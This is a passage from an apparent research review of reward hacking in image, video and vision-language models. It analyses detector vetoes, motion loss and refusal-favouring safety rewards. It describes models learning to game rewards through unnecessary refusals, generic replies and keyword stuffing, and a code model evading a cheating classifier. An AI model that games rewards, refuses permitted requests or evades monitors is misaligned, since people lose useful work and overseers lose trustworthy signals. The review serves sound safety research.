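Ban and colleagues therefore added a second checklist of constraints. Its questions check, for instance, that a plain background is empty and that the image has no prominent objects the user didn't request. These questions don't suit every prompt. A user who wants an Impressionist country road may be happy to see flowers beside it, so a language model labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open before training. The constraint reward applies only to the strict prompts, about 31% of the training set.

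Because this gate depends only on the prompt, the policy can't exploit it by drawing a different image, but the classifier can still mislabel a prompt. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the classifier on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases. The classifier missed 22 of the 122 prompts they considered strict, and of the 120 it called strict, they had labelled 20 neutral or open.

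The gate raised the win rate from 0.605 to 0.642. Without it, the model tended to remove harmless background detail along with the unwanted additions.

### Adding the terms

The recipe uses a form of decoupled normalisation, but it standardises each term over the whole training batch instead of within each prompt's group. The combined reward is

R = z_pref + z_faith + g × z_constr

Each z is a standardised score, and g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. The team gave every term a weight of 1 and didn't tune the weights.

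Using the batch's standard deviation avoids enlarging tiny differences between near-identical images, but equal weights then don't guarantee equal influence. If faithfulness scores vary a lot between prompts but little among the 24 images for the same prompt, the faithfulness term will have little effect on which images training reinforces.

### From an audit to a veto

After this first stage, Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the best checkpoint and found two recurring faults. Some images contained unrequested, garbled text, such as strings of letters on a napkin. Others drifted towards photorealism when the prompt named another style, such as storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow's.

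They built a detector for each fault with the same vision-language model that answers the checklists. The text detector uses only the finished image. The photorealism detector runs only when the prompt requests a style other than photography. It compares the finished image with the frozen base model's image for the same prompt, because it is hard to tell from one image whether the style has drifted.

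The detectors act as a veto on the preference score:

z′ = z − v·max(z, 0)

Here z is the standardised preference score, and v is 1 if either detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. If z is 1.2 and a detector finds garbled text, z′ is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. If z is −0.7, max(z, 0) is 0, so z′ is also −0.7. The faithfulness and constraint scores don't change in either case.

The obvious alternative is to add a fourth term that rewards images for passing the detectors. The trouble is that the policy can then earn reward just by satisfying a detector, for instance by drawing plain images with no lettering at all. Suppose 10% of images fail. A standardised pass is then worth +0.33 and a failure −3.00, which gives these totals for preference and detection together:

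| Image | No detector | Added reward | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking, clean | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| Striking, with garbled text | 1.20 | −1.80 | 0 |
| Dull, clean | −0.50 | −0.17 | −0.50 |

With the added reward, the dull image scores far higher than the striking one with garbled text, so the policy gains a lot by avoiding any risk of a fault. With the veto, the dull image gets no extra reward for being free of the fault, and the policy can score higher only by making an image that is both attractive and fault-free.

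In the printed formula, a score of zero is the batch average, so the veto does nothing on a prompt where every image scores below that average. If four images score −1.0, −0.8, −0.5 and −0.2, and only the last has garbled text, that image still has the highest preference score for the prompt. This could happen often, because the preference model learns only from pairs of images for the same prompt, which leaves its average score for each prompt largely arbitrary. Subtracting the mean score of each prompt's images before applying the veto would probably fix this.

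### What the ablations show

The table shows win rates against the base model. Ban and colleagues ran the recipe with their own preference model and with the public PickScore model, and used GPT-5.4 as a second judge.

| Training reward | Arena model, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
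| First stage (with gated constraints) | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| First stage and added detector reward | 0.526 | 0.473 | 0.419 | 0.411 |
| First stage and veto | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Average of first-stage and veto models | **0.660** | **0.572** | **0.626** | **0.623** |

The veto beats the added reward by 9 to 17 percentage points in all four columns. On 791 prompts from a public benchmark, the win rates were 0.563 for the veto and 0.467 for the added reward. However, the team tested the added reward only at a weight of 1. At that weight, one failure in the example above outweighs almost any difference in preference, so a smaller weight might have done much better.

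Rewarding clean images instead of penalising faulty ones also makes little difference, because the two differ only by a constant, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. The veto is distinct because it can never take away more than the image's positive preference score.

Additive terms can also succeed, as Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward did for realism. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) subtracted 0.5 from a text-only model's reward for each fault a judge found. In creative writing, this raised the final score on a separate benchmark from 54.8 to 60.5.

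Text-only evidence also supports vetoes. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version that cancels the whole reward when a response breaks a rule against a known exploit. This veto beat averaging those rules with the other criteria on all three of their benchmarks. They warn that a veto also magnifies the harm from a badly written rule. The Arena results fit this warning. The win rate with the Arena preference model fell from 0.635 to 0.559 when the detectors ran on every prompt, including those where the user wanted the supposed fault.

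### Did the detectors help?

The evidence for using the detectors as a veto instead of an added reward is much stronger than the evidence for using them at all. The veto model did slightly worse than the first-stage model in three of the four columns and tied with it at 0.563 on the public benchmark.

The detectors changed the kind of images that won. Clean text accounted for 9% of the veto model's wins, compared with 3% for the first-stage model, and faithfulness accounted for 16%, compared with 9%. But the veto model also had more clear losses to the base model, 234 compared with 204. Counting garbled and wrongly photorealistic images before and after adding the detectors would test them more directly than an overall win rate.

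The detectors may help mainly by producing a second model to average with the first. The two models shared only 92 of their clear losses, which suggests that they had different weaknesses. Ban and colleagues averaged the two models' parameter changes, much as in rewarded soups, and got the best result in every column. Averaging two checkpoints from the veto run gave 0.644 with the Arena preference model and 0.561 with PickScore, compared with 0.660 and 0.626 from averaging the two different models. The Arena difference is small enough to be chance. The second model also may not need detectors, since another first-stage run with a different random seed might have complemented the first one just as well.

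Fixed detectors may also stop working. An image that fools the detector keeps its full preference score, so even a veto, which adds no reward for a clean result, leaves the policy an incentive to evade detection. In *hacktrace* (2026), which trained models to write code, one penalty used a simple text classifier to detect cheating. Later in training, 46% of the solutions that passed the tests involved cheating, and the classifier usually rated them as less suspicious than honest ones.

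Baldo and colleagues try to adapt the penalties as the policy changes by having a language model inspect 32 outputs every five steps and write new ones. In their counselling task, training on the preference model alone made about 60% of replies begin with "Okay". The habit spread in the same way with the evolving penalties until one explicitly covered it. The Arena recipe has only one audit, so it would miss any exploit that appeared during the second stage.

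### The live ratings

Arena also entered the models in its public leaderboard, where users vote without knowing which model made each image. FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1,133 to 1,190 after the first stage and to 1,202 after averaging, with margins of error of about 13 or 14 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. This 69-point gain would have separated 27th place from 10th in the June 2026 rankings (Arena, 2026).

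This is good evidence that the whole recipe made images that Arena's users prefer. It doesn't show much about the detectors, because the veto model has no live rating of its own and the 12-point gain from averaging is within the margin of error.

The first stage also worked on Ideogram-4, a separately developed generator with 9.3 billion parameters. Training on the Arena preference score alone gave a win rate of 0.266, while the first stage reached 0.553. Ban and colleagues had to add a reward for correct lettering because training without it damaged the model's ability to write text. The live rating rose from 1,204 to 1,224, a gain only slightly larger than the margin of error. Ban and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking in this model and didn't add detectors.

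The study's smaller differences are unreliable for several reasons. Each result comes from one random seed, and the reported confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The team also chose the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts on which it reports the main results, which tends to inflate them. On the public benchmark, which avoids this problem, the first stage scored 0.563 and the simpler combination of preference and faithfulness scored 0.556, so the constraint checklist may add little for ordinary prompts.

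Arena also has a commercial interest in the result, and it trained the preference model on votes from the same platform that produced the live ratings. The live votes are blind and concern new images, so they are a fair test of what Arena's users like, but a weaker test of whether other people would agree or whether the images follow their prompts. The PickScore runs help with this concern by showing that the recipe doesn't depend on Arena's private data.

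### Learning the weights from votes

Equal weights worked in the Arena recipe, but nobody has shown they are the best choice. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the Arena recipe, instead learns weights from people's choices between images. A vision-language model scores each image from 0 to 1 on each of several written rules, such as whether it has the right number of objects, and the reward is the weighted sum of these scores. The method fits the weights so that the difference between two images' rewards predicts which one people prefer, using the same formula as for a preference model.

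Suppose two rules have weights of 2 and 1. If image A scores 0.9 and 0.5 and image B scores 0.6 and 0.8, the weighted difference is 0.3 and the predicted chance that people prefer A is 57%. The fitting procedure also penalizes large weights, which pushes the weights of redundant or uninformative rules to exactly zero. The team then looks for pairs that the rules rank wrongly, has a model write new rules to explain them, and fits the weights again.

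Learning the rules takes only 256 pairs of images. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the learned rules agreed with human choices on 62.5% of pairs in an unfamiliar benchmark, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3, which learned from about a million pairs. HPSv3 was clearly better on its own test data. Agreement for the learned rules started at 59.1%, and much of the improvement came from finding better rules. Fitting the weights raised agreement to 59.2%, and allowing only positive weights raised it to 60.1%, probably because a negative weight would reward an image for breaking a rule that describes good images. The rest came from adding new rules and choosing the initial pairs more carefully.

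The learned rules also worked as a training reward. Kao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and measured how well it followed short prompts. The score rose from 65.3 to 68.8 with HPSv3 and to 71.6 with the learned rules. When 30 people chose the best of four models' images for 20 prompts, they picked the image from the model trained with the learned rules 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

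Learned weights may fail to prevent reward hacking because a rule gets weight only if it helps explain the choices in the training pairs. If hardly any of the 256 pairs contains garbled text, a rule against it will get a weight of zero, even though the policy may later learn to produce such text. Weights fitted to ordinary images therefore can't replace an audit of the trained model's outputs.

They also apply the same priorities to every prompt, although spelling matters more on a poster than in a landscape. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing new criteria and weights for each prompt before comparing two images. With 9 billion parameters, it agreed with human choices on 72.0% of pairs in a text-to-image benchmark. *RubricRL* (2025) also writes criteria for each prompt but takes a plain average of the yes-or-no answers. No published experiment compares fixed,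 learned and prompt-specific weights on the same criteria, so it is unclear how much the weights themselves contribute.

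## Loss of motion in video generation

A generated video has to look right in each frame and also move, but most automatic scores measure only how it looks. Developers commonly score individual frames with an image preference model, check whether they match the text, and add a smoothness term that is higher when neighbouring frames are more alike. A nearly still video can score well on all three measures.

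Suppose the reward is the average of an image score s over a video's T frames:

R = (1/T) Σₜ s(fₜ) ≤ maxₜ s(fₜ)

Repeating the best frame for the whole video never lowers this reward and usually raises it, just as a single picture can maximise an image generator's expected reward. The text-match score may not fall either, because a single frame can show a dog in mid-run. Motion is thus an omitted attribute of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described. The smoothness term adds to the problem because it rises as motion disappears and reaches its maximum when every frame is the same.

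In *Reward-Forcing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw motion decrease when they trained a video generator with ImageReward, which scores single images. Scoring randomly chosen frames instead of only the last one reduced motion by more than 10 percentage points. They suggest that an image reward favours static detail because it does not measure movement between frames.

Researchers usually measure motion with optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Dynamic degree, a benchmark score from 0 to 100, uses optical flow to measure how much a model's videos move.

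### How reward models and people judge suppressed motion

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests rewards for models that edit existing videos. If a user asks for a different coat on a walking person, the person should keep walking. The researchers made three copies of each edited video with less motion but the same length. "Hold-2" shows every second frame twice, "hold-4" every fourth frame four times, and the frozen copy repeats the first frame throughout. The researchers then checked which of the four versions each reward scored highest.

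| Reward | How often a copy with less motion scored highest |
|---|---|
| Composite of text match, similarity to the source and smoothness | 97% |
| The same composite without smoothness | 62% |
| VideoScore, a learned video reward | 80% |
| VideoReward, another learned reward | 76% |
| VideoReward's motion-quality score alone | **98%** |

Choosing at random would select one of the three copies 75% of the time. The overall scores of VideoScore and VideoReward therefore barely respond to the difference in motion, while the full composite and the motion-quality score clearly favour less motion. The motion-quality score may penalise jerky or distorted movement, which a frozen clip can't contain.

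Claude Opus 4.8, a general vision-language model, detected complete freezing but not milder suppression of motion. On a seven-point scale, it gave the originals an average of 5.29, the frozen copies 3.71 and the hold-2 copies 5.38. Human raters did notice the milder suppression. In 500 votes, 25 raters preferred the original to the hold-2 copy 96% of the time and to the hold-4 copy 98% of the time.

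Human preferences can still introduce the bias. *DenseDPO* (2025) reports that annotators tend to prefer slow-motion clips without artifacts to lively clips with them. VisionReward, a reward model whose weights come from human choices, inherits this tendency and favours static videos. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' raters rejecting held copies, because a held copy stutters without having fewer faults, whereas a slower generated video may have fewer. The raters didn't see smooth slow-motion copies, so it is unclear whether they would have rejected those as firmly.

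### Motion loss during training

The training evidence comes from two kinds of optimisation. Li and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) used reward gradients, the approach behind Clark and colleagues' DRaFT. *GraftOOD* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning.

| Study | Optimisation | Score | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Gradients, changing one video's initial noise | Text match 0.61 → 0.72 | −55% |
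| Li and colleagues | Gradients, fine-tuning the model | Text match +0.05 | −61% |
| Su and colleagues | Gradients, fine-tuning the model | Reward 0.636 → 0.742 | Dynamic degree 68.06 → 27.78 |
| Fu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | HPSv3 4.70 → 8.10 | Dynamic degree 48.61 → 4.86 |

The 61% fall in motion covers only edits that had real motion to begin with, and the reported significance test implies there were only six. Across all the videos, motion fell by 28%. The same composite reward raised motion by 19% on a second generator, CogVideoX-2b, so the exploit depends on the model as well as the reward. Another of Su and colleagues' runs with a fixed reward preserved motion but lost image quality.

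Fu and colleagues' result is stronger evidence about reinforcement learning. They trained the same generator with three algorithms, and the algorithms that raised HPSv3 more also reduced motion more. The final HPSv3 scores were 5.11, 7.23 and 8.10, and the corresponding dynamic degree scores were 28.67, 14.24 and 4.86.

Some held-out scores improved even in the run that lost the most motion. VisionReward rose from 1.26 to 5.11, and VideoReward's motion-quality score from −0.34 to 0.47. When Fu and colleagues trained directly on that motion-quality score, dynamic degree fell again.

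The incentive to reduce motion comes from the reward, so it exists under both direct optimisation with reward gradients and reinforcement learning, but the speed at which motion is lost may differ. Reward gradients can find small changes that no ordinary sample contains, and one of Su and colleagues' unrestrained runs produced blurred videos within about 15 updates. Reinforcement learning can reinforce stiller videos only after the policy has sampled them.

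### Adding a motion term

The most direct fix is to reward motion. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) states that GRPO training with HPSv3 alone made videos more static, and that adding a separate motion reward counteracted this. That reward was VideoReward's model fine-tuned on the company's own labels, which may explain why it worked better than the public version did for Fu and colleagues. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also uses the amount of motion as one of its six rewards.

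*DynaForcing* (2026), on streaming avatars, instead uses a motion score as a multiplier. It trains a fast generator to match a slower one and gives samples with more motion more influence on each update. The weighting addresses the same problem, since static videos could satisfy the original training objective.

But a motion term doesn't always prevent this loss. When Fu and colleagues added a reward based on optical flow to HPSv3, dynamic degree still fell, though by less. A larger weight might have prevented the decline, but the policy could then earn the reward with the wrong kind of motion, since a body that melts from one frame to the next also produces optical flow. One of their models reached a dynamic degree of 58.26, well above the original generator's 48.61, but an example video showed deformed characters. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a high dynamic degree doesn't establish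 coherent motion.

Li and colleagues found that the amount of motion in an edited video had almost no correlation with human quality ratings (−0.09), while how closely that motion matched the source video's had a correlation of 0.40. For editing, it therefore makes more sense to reward motion that matches the source than to reward more motion. Adding a term for this match to their original reward model reduced the share of cases in which it chose a copy with suppressed motion from 51% to 31%. The term can't be used when generating video from text alone, because there is no source video to compare against.

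### A reward model that receives motion directly

Li and colleagues then changed the reward model itself. A simple classifier using the original model's internal features could separate frozen clips from real edits with 96% accuracy, but it was no better than chance on hold-2 and hold-4. They therefore gave the model the differences between neighbouring frames as an extra input:

Δₜ = tanh(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)

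Here xₜ is frame t, and tanh limits the effect of very large changes. A frozen clip gives zero everywhere, so the model no longer has to detect stillness from features that are barely sensitive to it.

The model learned from pairs in which the real edit should beat a copy with less motion. In other pairs, the real edit had to beat fake motion, made by randomly shifting and rotating each frame. A third part of the training, the anchor, kept the model's scores close to the original model's ratings of ordinary edits. Removing each part caused a different fault:

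| Version | Prefers original to hold-2 | Rejects fake motion | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| No frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| No fake-motion examples | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| No anchor to the original ratings | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The full model never scored a suppressed copy highest. It also scored the original above a smooth version that was five times slower in 95% of cases, although it wasn't trained on such clips. It did less well on copies with coherent motion taken from another video, matching the human majority in 77% of those comparisons. A policy might therefore still exploit it with plausible but wrong movement.

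Fine-tuning on this reward increased motion by only 1% on the first generator and 9% on CogVideoX-2b. However, it didn't improve text match on the first generator, which the composite reward had raised. The new reward may have preserved motion partly by changing the videos very little. Human ratings of the fine-tuned models' edits would help settle this.

### Retraining the reward model with the generator

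Su and colleagues attribute the failure to the generator's output drifting away from the videos used to train the reward model. Their reward model scores latents, the compressed form of a video before a decoder turns it into pixels. Their method, CORE, keeps retraining the reward model as the generator changes.

The reward model gets several updates, ten in the main description, before each generator update. Each uses a preferred real video, a less-preferred real video and a newly generated one, all for the same prompt. The reward model learns to score the preferred video above both others. The comparison between real videos matters because a model that only separates real from generated videos could rely on artifacts that have little to do with quality.

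Retraining alone wasn't enough. In two runs, dynamic degree first rose above 80 and then fell to 16.67 and 19.44. The generator in these runs was trying to reach a fixed score of 0.9, but the reward model gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so the pressure to raise the score never stopped. CORE uses a relative target instead:

loss = max(0, score of real video − score of generated video)

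Once the generated video scores as high as the real one, this loss is zero and gives the generator no gradient. The loss was zero in 44% of updates. From the same checkpoint, training with the fixed target gave a dynamic degree of 56.94, while training with the relative target gave 69.44, close to the untrained generator's 68.06.

CORE also pulls the generated video's features towards those of the real video for the same prompt. This raised dynamic degree to 86.72 in the main results, though the appendix lists 81.9 and 84.7 for runs of the full method. Su and colleagues attribute the increase to the generator copying camera and object motion from the real videos. Image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.40 in the main results and to about 61 in the appendix, close to the 60 reached with a fixed reward. The relative target alone looks safer for a developer who only wants to preserve existing motion.

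CORE relies on reward gradients, and Su and colleagues tested it only on a generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The stopping rule could be adapted to GRPO by capping each rollout's reward at the score of a real video. If every rollout reached the cap, all the advantages would be zero. None of these studies tested such a cap.

### Learning from outside videos

Fu and colleagues left the reward unchanged and gave the policy videos from other generators to imitate. They collected 9,588 of these videos, four for each of 2,397 prompts. In the main GraftOOD run, about one group in six used these prompts and contained four outside videos and four new rollouts, so outside videos made up only about one training sample in twelve. The rollouts received advantages relative to one another, while the model learned to reproduce the outside videos directly.

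| Training | HPSv3 | Dynamic degree | VisionReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.70 | 48.61 | 1.26 |
| Reward only | 8.10 | 4.86 | 5.11 |
| Two outside videos in one group in six | 7.60 | 31.41 | 5.34 |
| Four outside videos in one group in six | 7.32 | 44.41 | 5.08 |
| Four outside videos in half the groups | 6.68 | 48.68 | 3.97 |

The main run, in the fourth row, recovered about 90% of the lost dynamic degree and kept 77% of the gain in HPSv3. This is a good trade if the motion is coherent, but Fu and colleagues report no human ratings to confirm that it is.

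They also don't report a model that only imitates the outside videos. Those videos have an average HPSv3 score of 9.7, higher than any of the trained models, so imitation could explain some of the improvement in quality as well as the motion. The method also depends on having better generators to learn from, which a frontier developer may not have.

### Rewards that check where things move

A reward that responds to motion can cause the opposite problem, where the video keeps its motion but the motion is wrong. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a generator to make videos of a ball finding its way through a maze. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, the generator learned to move the ball smoothly along wrong paths. On regular mazes, 33.3% of videos followed the correct path exactly after imitation training, compared with 11.1% after training on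 the judge's score. The judge also gave a perfect score to a video with visible glitches.

They replaced the judge with a program that tracks the ball and compares its path with the known solution:

R = 0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × precision + 0.2 × maze fidelity

Exact match is 1 only if every step is correct. Precision is the share of the path completed before the first mistake. Maze fidelity measures how much of the background stays unchanged, which discourages the policy from solving a maze by removing its walls. If the ball takes six correct steps out of ten and the maze stays intact, the reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5. A still video earns only the 0.2 for fidelity, so staying still is no longer a good strategy.

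With this reward, exact matches on regular mazes rose to 61.1%. Using exact match alone as the reward reached 58.3%, so most of the improvement came from checking the path at all. Among the other puzzles, exact matches rose from 65.3% to 94.4% on three-dimensional mazes but fell from 56.9% to 47.9% on mazes with curved paths.

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, exact matches rose from 4.2% to 30.6%, but maze fidelity fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. The loss of fidelity lowered the weighted reward by only 0.04, while gains on the other two terms raised it by about 0.09. The policy may therefore have improved its score partly by altering the puzzle. A sensible alternative would be a gate that rewards the path only when the maze stays intact.

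As with SVG code, imitation training had to come first, because exact matches stayed at zero without it. Path rewards also need a known correct path, so they can be used for mazes but not for a request such as a dog running on a beach.

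## Reward hacking in models that answer questions about images

Rewards for models that answer questions about images usually score only the text, because a program can check a short written answer much more easily than a picture or a video. A model can earn these rewards by refusing, guessing or relying on the wording of the question. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied these failures across several rewards, model sizes and training algorithms in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*.

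### Safety questions and the rewards

The experiments use Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models, at four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the tests use safety questions, in which the model receives an image and a request and should answer if the request is harmless and refuse if it is dangerous. Each model was first trained to imitate 2,439 examples, then trained with GRPO on 649 others. A smaller group of tests uses questions about charts.

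The outcome-only reward depends on the request's risk label and on whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot":

| Request | Refusal | Any other response |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

This favours refusing when the policy is unsure. If a request is risky with probability p and otherwise harmless, the expected reward is 3p − 1.5(1 − p) for refusing and the negative of that for answering, so refusing is better whenever p is above one third.

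The reward also does not depend on what an answer contains. All the safety rewards subtract 0.01 per word and add 0.1 for responses longer than five words, so a vague six-word reply to a harmless request scores 1.54, while a helpful 100-word reply scores 0.60. Yao and colleagues emphasise unnecessary refusals, but this reward also encourages short, useless answers.

Their answer-matching reward gives half weight to a similar set of scores for refusing or answering, and adds

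3 × √(share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response)

A response containing a quarter of those words gains 1.5, and one containing all of them gains 3. This reward also no longer favours refusals of ambiguous requests. A third reward adds a check on visual evidence.

### Four measures of hacking

After training, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the outputs. It had the image, the request, the risk label and a reference answer. Yao and colleagues calculated four measures from its judgements:

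- The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of outputs that the judge labels as hacking, for example because they refuse unnecessarily or give a generic reply.
- The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share, but only among outputs that earn a higher training reward than the imitation-trained model's output for the same question.
- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the judge's quality score, from 0 to 10, compared with the imitation-trained model. The "oracle" is the judge, and a negative gap means that quality fell.
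- The worse rate is the share of outputs with a lower quality score than the imitation-trained model's output.

Suppose the judge labels 300 of 1,000 outputs as hacked, so RHR is 30%. The reward rose for 600 of the outputs, and 270 of those are hacked, so NRFR is 45%. Of the other 400 outputs, only 30, or 7.5%, are hacked. Hacking is therefore much more common where the reward rose, which suggests that training is reinforcing it.

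Yao and colleagues found that NRFR was higher than RHR with both the outcome-only and answer-matching rewards, in models with 2 and 32 billion parameters. They take this to confirm that reinforcement learning creates new failures. But NRFR doesn't account for whether the earlier output was already a failure. In the example, the imitation-trained model might already have refused unnecessarily on 250 of the 270 questions. If training only shortened those refusals, the length penalty would shrink and the reward would rise. NRFR would still be 45%, even though only 20 of the failures were new. Counting the questions where a good output became a hacked one would measure new failures more directly.

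The quality scores are better evidence of harm because they compare the two models' responses to the same question. With the outcome-only reward, the smallest model's training reward rose while its average quality score fell by 0.98 points. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, assuming the judge's scores are a good estimate of the true goal.

### Better rewards and larger models

The table gives RHR on the safety questions. The last column adds requests whose risk is ambiguous.

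| Parameters | Outcome only | Answer matching | Answer matching and keyword evidence | Answer matching, with ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 30.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 19.9% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 19.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | **11.9%** | 14.1% | 15.8% |

Answer matching reduced hacking at every model size. The runs started from the same imitation-trained models, so this is good evidence that the reward affects how much models hack. Larger models also hacked less, but with the outcome-only reward, hacking barely fell between 8 and 32 billion parameters.

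The worse rate for the 32-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone was 54.9%, three times its RHR. Many of its answers had therefore lost quality without meeting the judge's description of hacking. The worse rate counts even tiny drops in score, so if two equally good models' scores differed only by chance, with no ties, about half the outputs would count as worse. The average drop of 0.64 points is clearer evidence that this model deteriorated.

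With answer matching, average quality rose at every model size, but many outputs still got worse: 41.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose average rose by only 0.01 points, and 26.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Ambiguous requests increased hacking. With the outcome-only reward, RHR rose from 42.6% to 48.1% for the smallest model. Of the 512 questions in the larger test, 182 were ambiguous, so if the rate on the others stayed the same, the model hacked the reward on about 58% of the ambiguous ones. This is unsurprising, because refusing them received a reward of 2.0 and answering them only 0.5, even though the reference response was an answer with a short safety note. Hacking also rose with answer matching, which favours answering them, so the faulty scores can't be the whole explanation. The training data changed too, so some of the increase may come from what the models learned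 rather than from harder test questions.

### Two ways to check visual evidence

Yao and colleagues then tried to reward answers that used the image. For each training image, a large model listed the visible objects, people, actions and other details, with an average of 19 entries. The keyword version of the evidence reward adds two terms to answer matching:

0.75 × √(share of the list mentioned) − 1.6 × (share of content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer)

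Mentioning five of 19 entries adds about 0.4, even if they are irrelevant to the question. A refusal that names objects in the picture can also get part of this bonus. The penalty is meant to discourage invented details, but it also applies to correct paraphrases. An accurate answer loses 0.8 if half of its content words appear in neither source. The policy can therefore score higher by copying likely keywords than by explaining what the image shows.

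RHR was 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher with this reward than with answer matching alone. The clean test has only 320 questions, so 2.2 points is seven outputs, and any one of these differences could be due to chance. But RHR increased at all four model sizes, and the increase was larger when the data included ambiguous requests. On that data, the smallest model's RHR rose from 30.6% to 36.7%. The keyword terms therefore probably did some harm.

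The semantic version replaces both terms with a judgement from Qwen3-VL-235B, which receives the image and the response during training. The judgement adds 1 to the reward if the image supports the response's main claims, adds 0.25 if it supports some of them, and subtracts 1 if the response shows no understanding of the image. The judge is instructed to reject refusals that only list objects, so adding keywords to a refusal no longer earns a bonus. With this reward, RHR fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

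The semantic checker was tested on chart questions and the keyword checker on safety questions, so the two results differ in task as well as checker. Yao and colleagues conclude that the checker's reliability determines whether visual evidence helps. This is plausible, but testing both checkers on both tasks would provide much stronger evidence. The 235-billion-parameter model also judged the final chart answers, so RHR was not a held-out measure for the chart questions. The policy may partly have learned what that judge accepts.

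### Three algorithms under an extreme reward

To compare training algorithms, Yao and colleagues used a deliberately bad reward. It gives +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with an extra penalty for long responses. The score does not depend on how risky the request is.

They compared GRPO with RLOO, which measures each rollout against the average of the others without dividing by the standard deviation, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping rules. The table gives RHR:

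| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% at all three sizes | | |
| RLOO | 67–68% at all three sizes | | |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

GRPO can weaken an extreme reward. Suppose one of eight rollouts contains the exact sentence and earns 5, while the others earn −1. RLOO gives the successful rollout an advantage of 5 − (−1) = 6. GRPO subtracts the group mean of −0.25 and divides by the group's standard deviation of 1.98, which gives 2.65.

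GRPO's lower rate may therefore mean only that it learns more slowly. In the 2-billion-parameter runs, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. GRPO might well reach the same result with longer training. Its slowness would also be a disadvantage if the reward were good. Even here, about half of GRPO's outputs counted as hacked. The required sentence is a reasonable reply to risky requests, so a model that always repeated it would still have an RHR below 100%.

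Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement with size to its separate upper and lower clipping limits. Their published settings list only one limit, 0.2, so this explanation is uncertain.

### Better scores from training without images

A reward for correct answers can also improve benchmark scores without teaching a model to see better. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems after replacing every diagram with a blank image or a random diagram from another problem. They then tested the models with the correct images on four benchmarks of visual mathematics:

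| Images during reinforcement fine-tuning | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement fine-tuning | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Correct images | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Random images | 42.5% | 54.2% |

Blank images gave about half of the normal gain for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one. The larger model had its best average with random images, but the 0.7-point lead could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a few responses reach the right answer through useful reasoning about an imagined diagram, and that the reward reinforces this reasoning. These responses count as hallucinations because they describe details that aren't in the image.

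These models still used images when answering. When the test images were blank, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 30.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on correct images, and almost as far for the one trained on blank images. Training had mostly improved how the models used visual information they could already extract. On one benchmark, normal training raised accuracy by 5.0 points on questions that gave most of the information in the text, but by only 0.8 points on questions that relied more on the image.

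Such gains count as reward hacking only if the goal is better visual understanding and that understanding gets worse.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, found such a decline in longer runs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems for 400 steps with the correct images. In two runs, its geometry score rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. But its score fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3% on a separate test of finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinates. That test uses pairs of images with the same question but different answers, and the model must get both right, so a model that ignores the image scores zero.

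### Tasks that require the image

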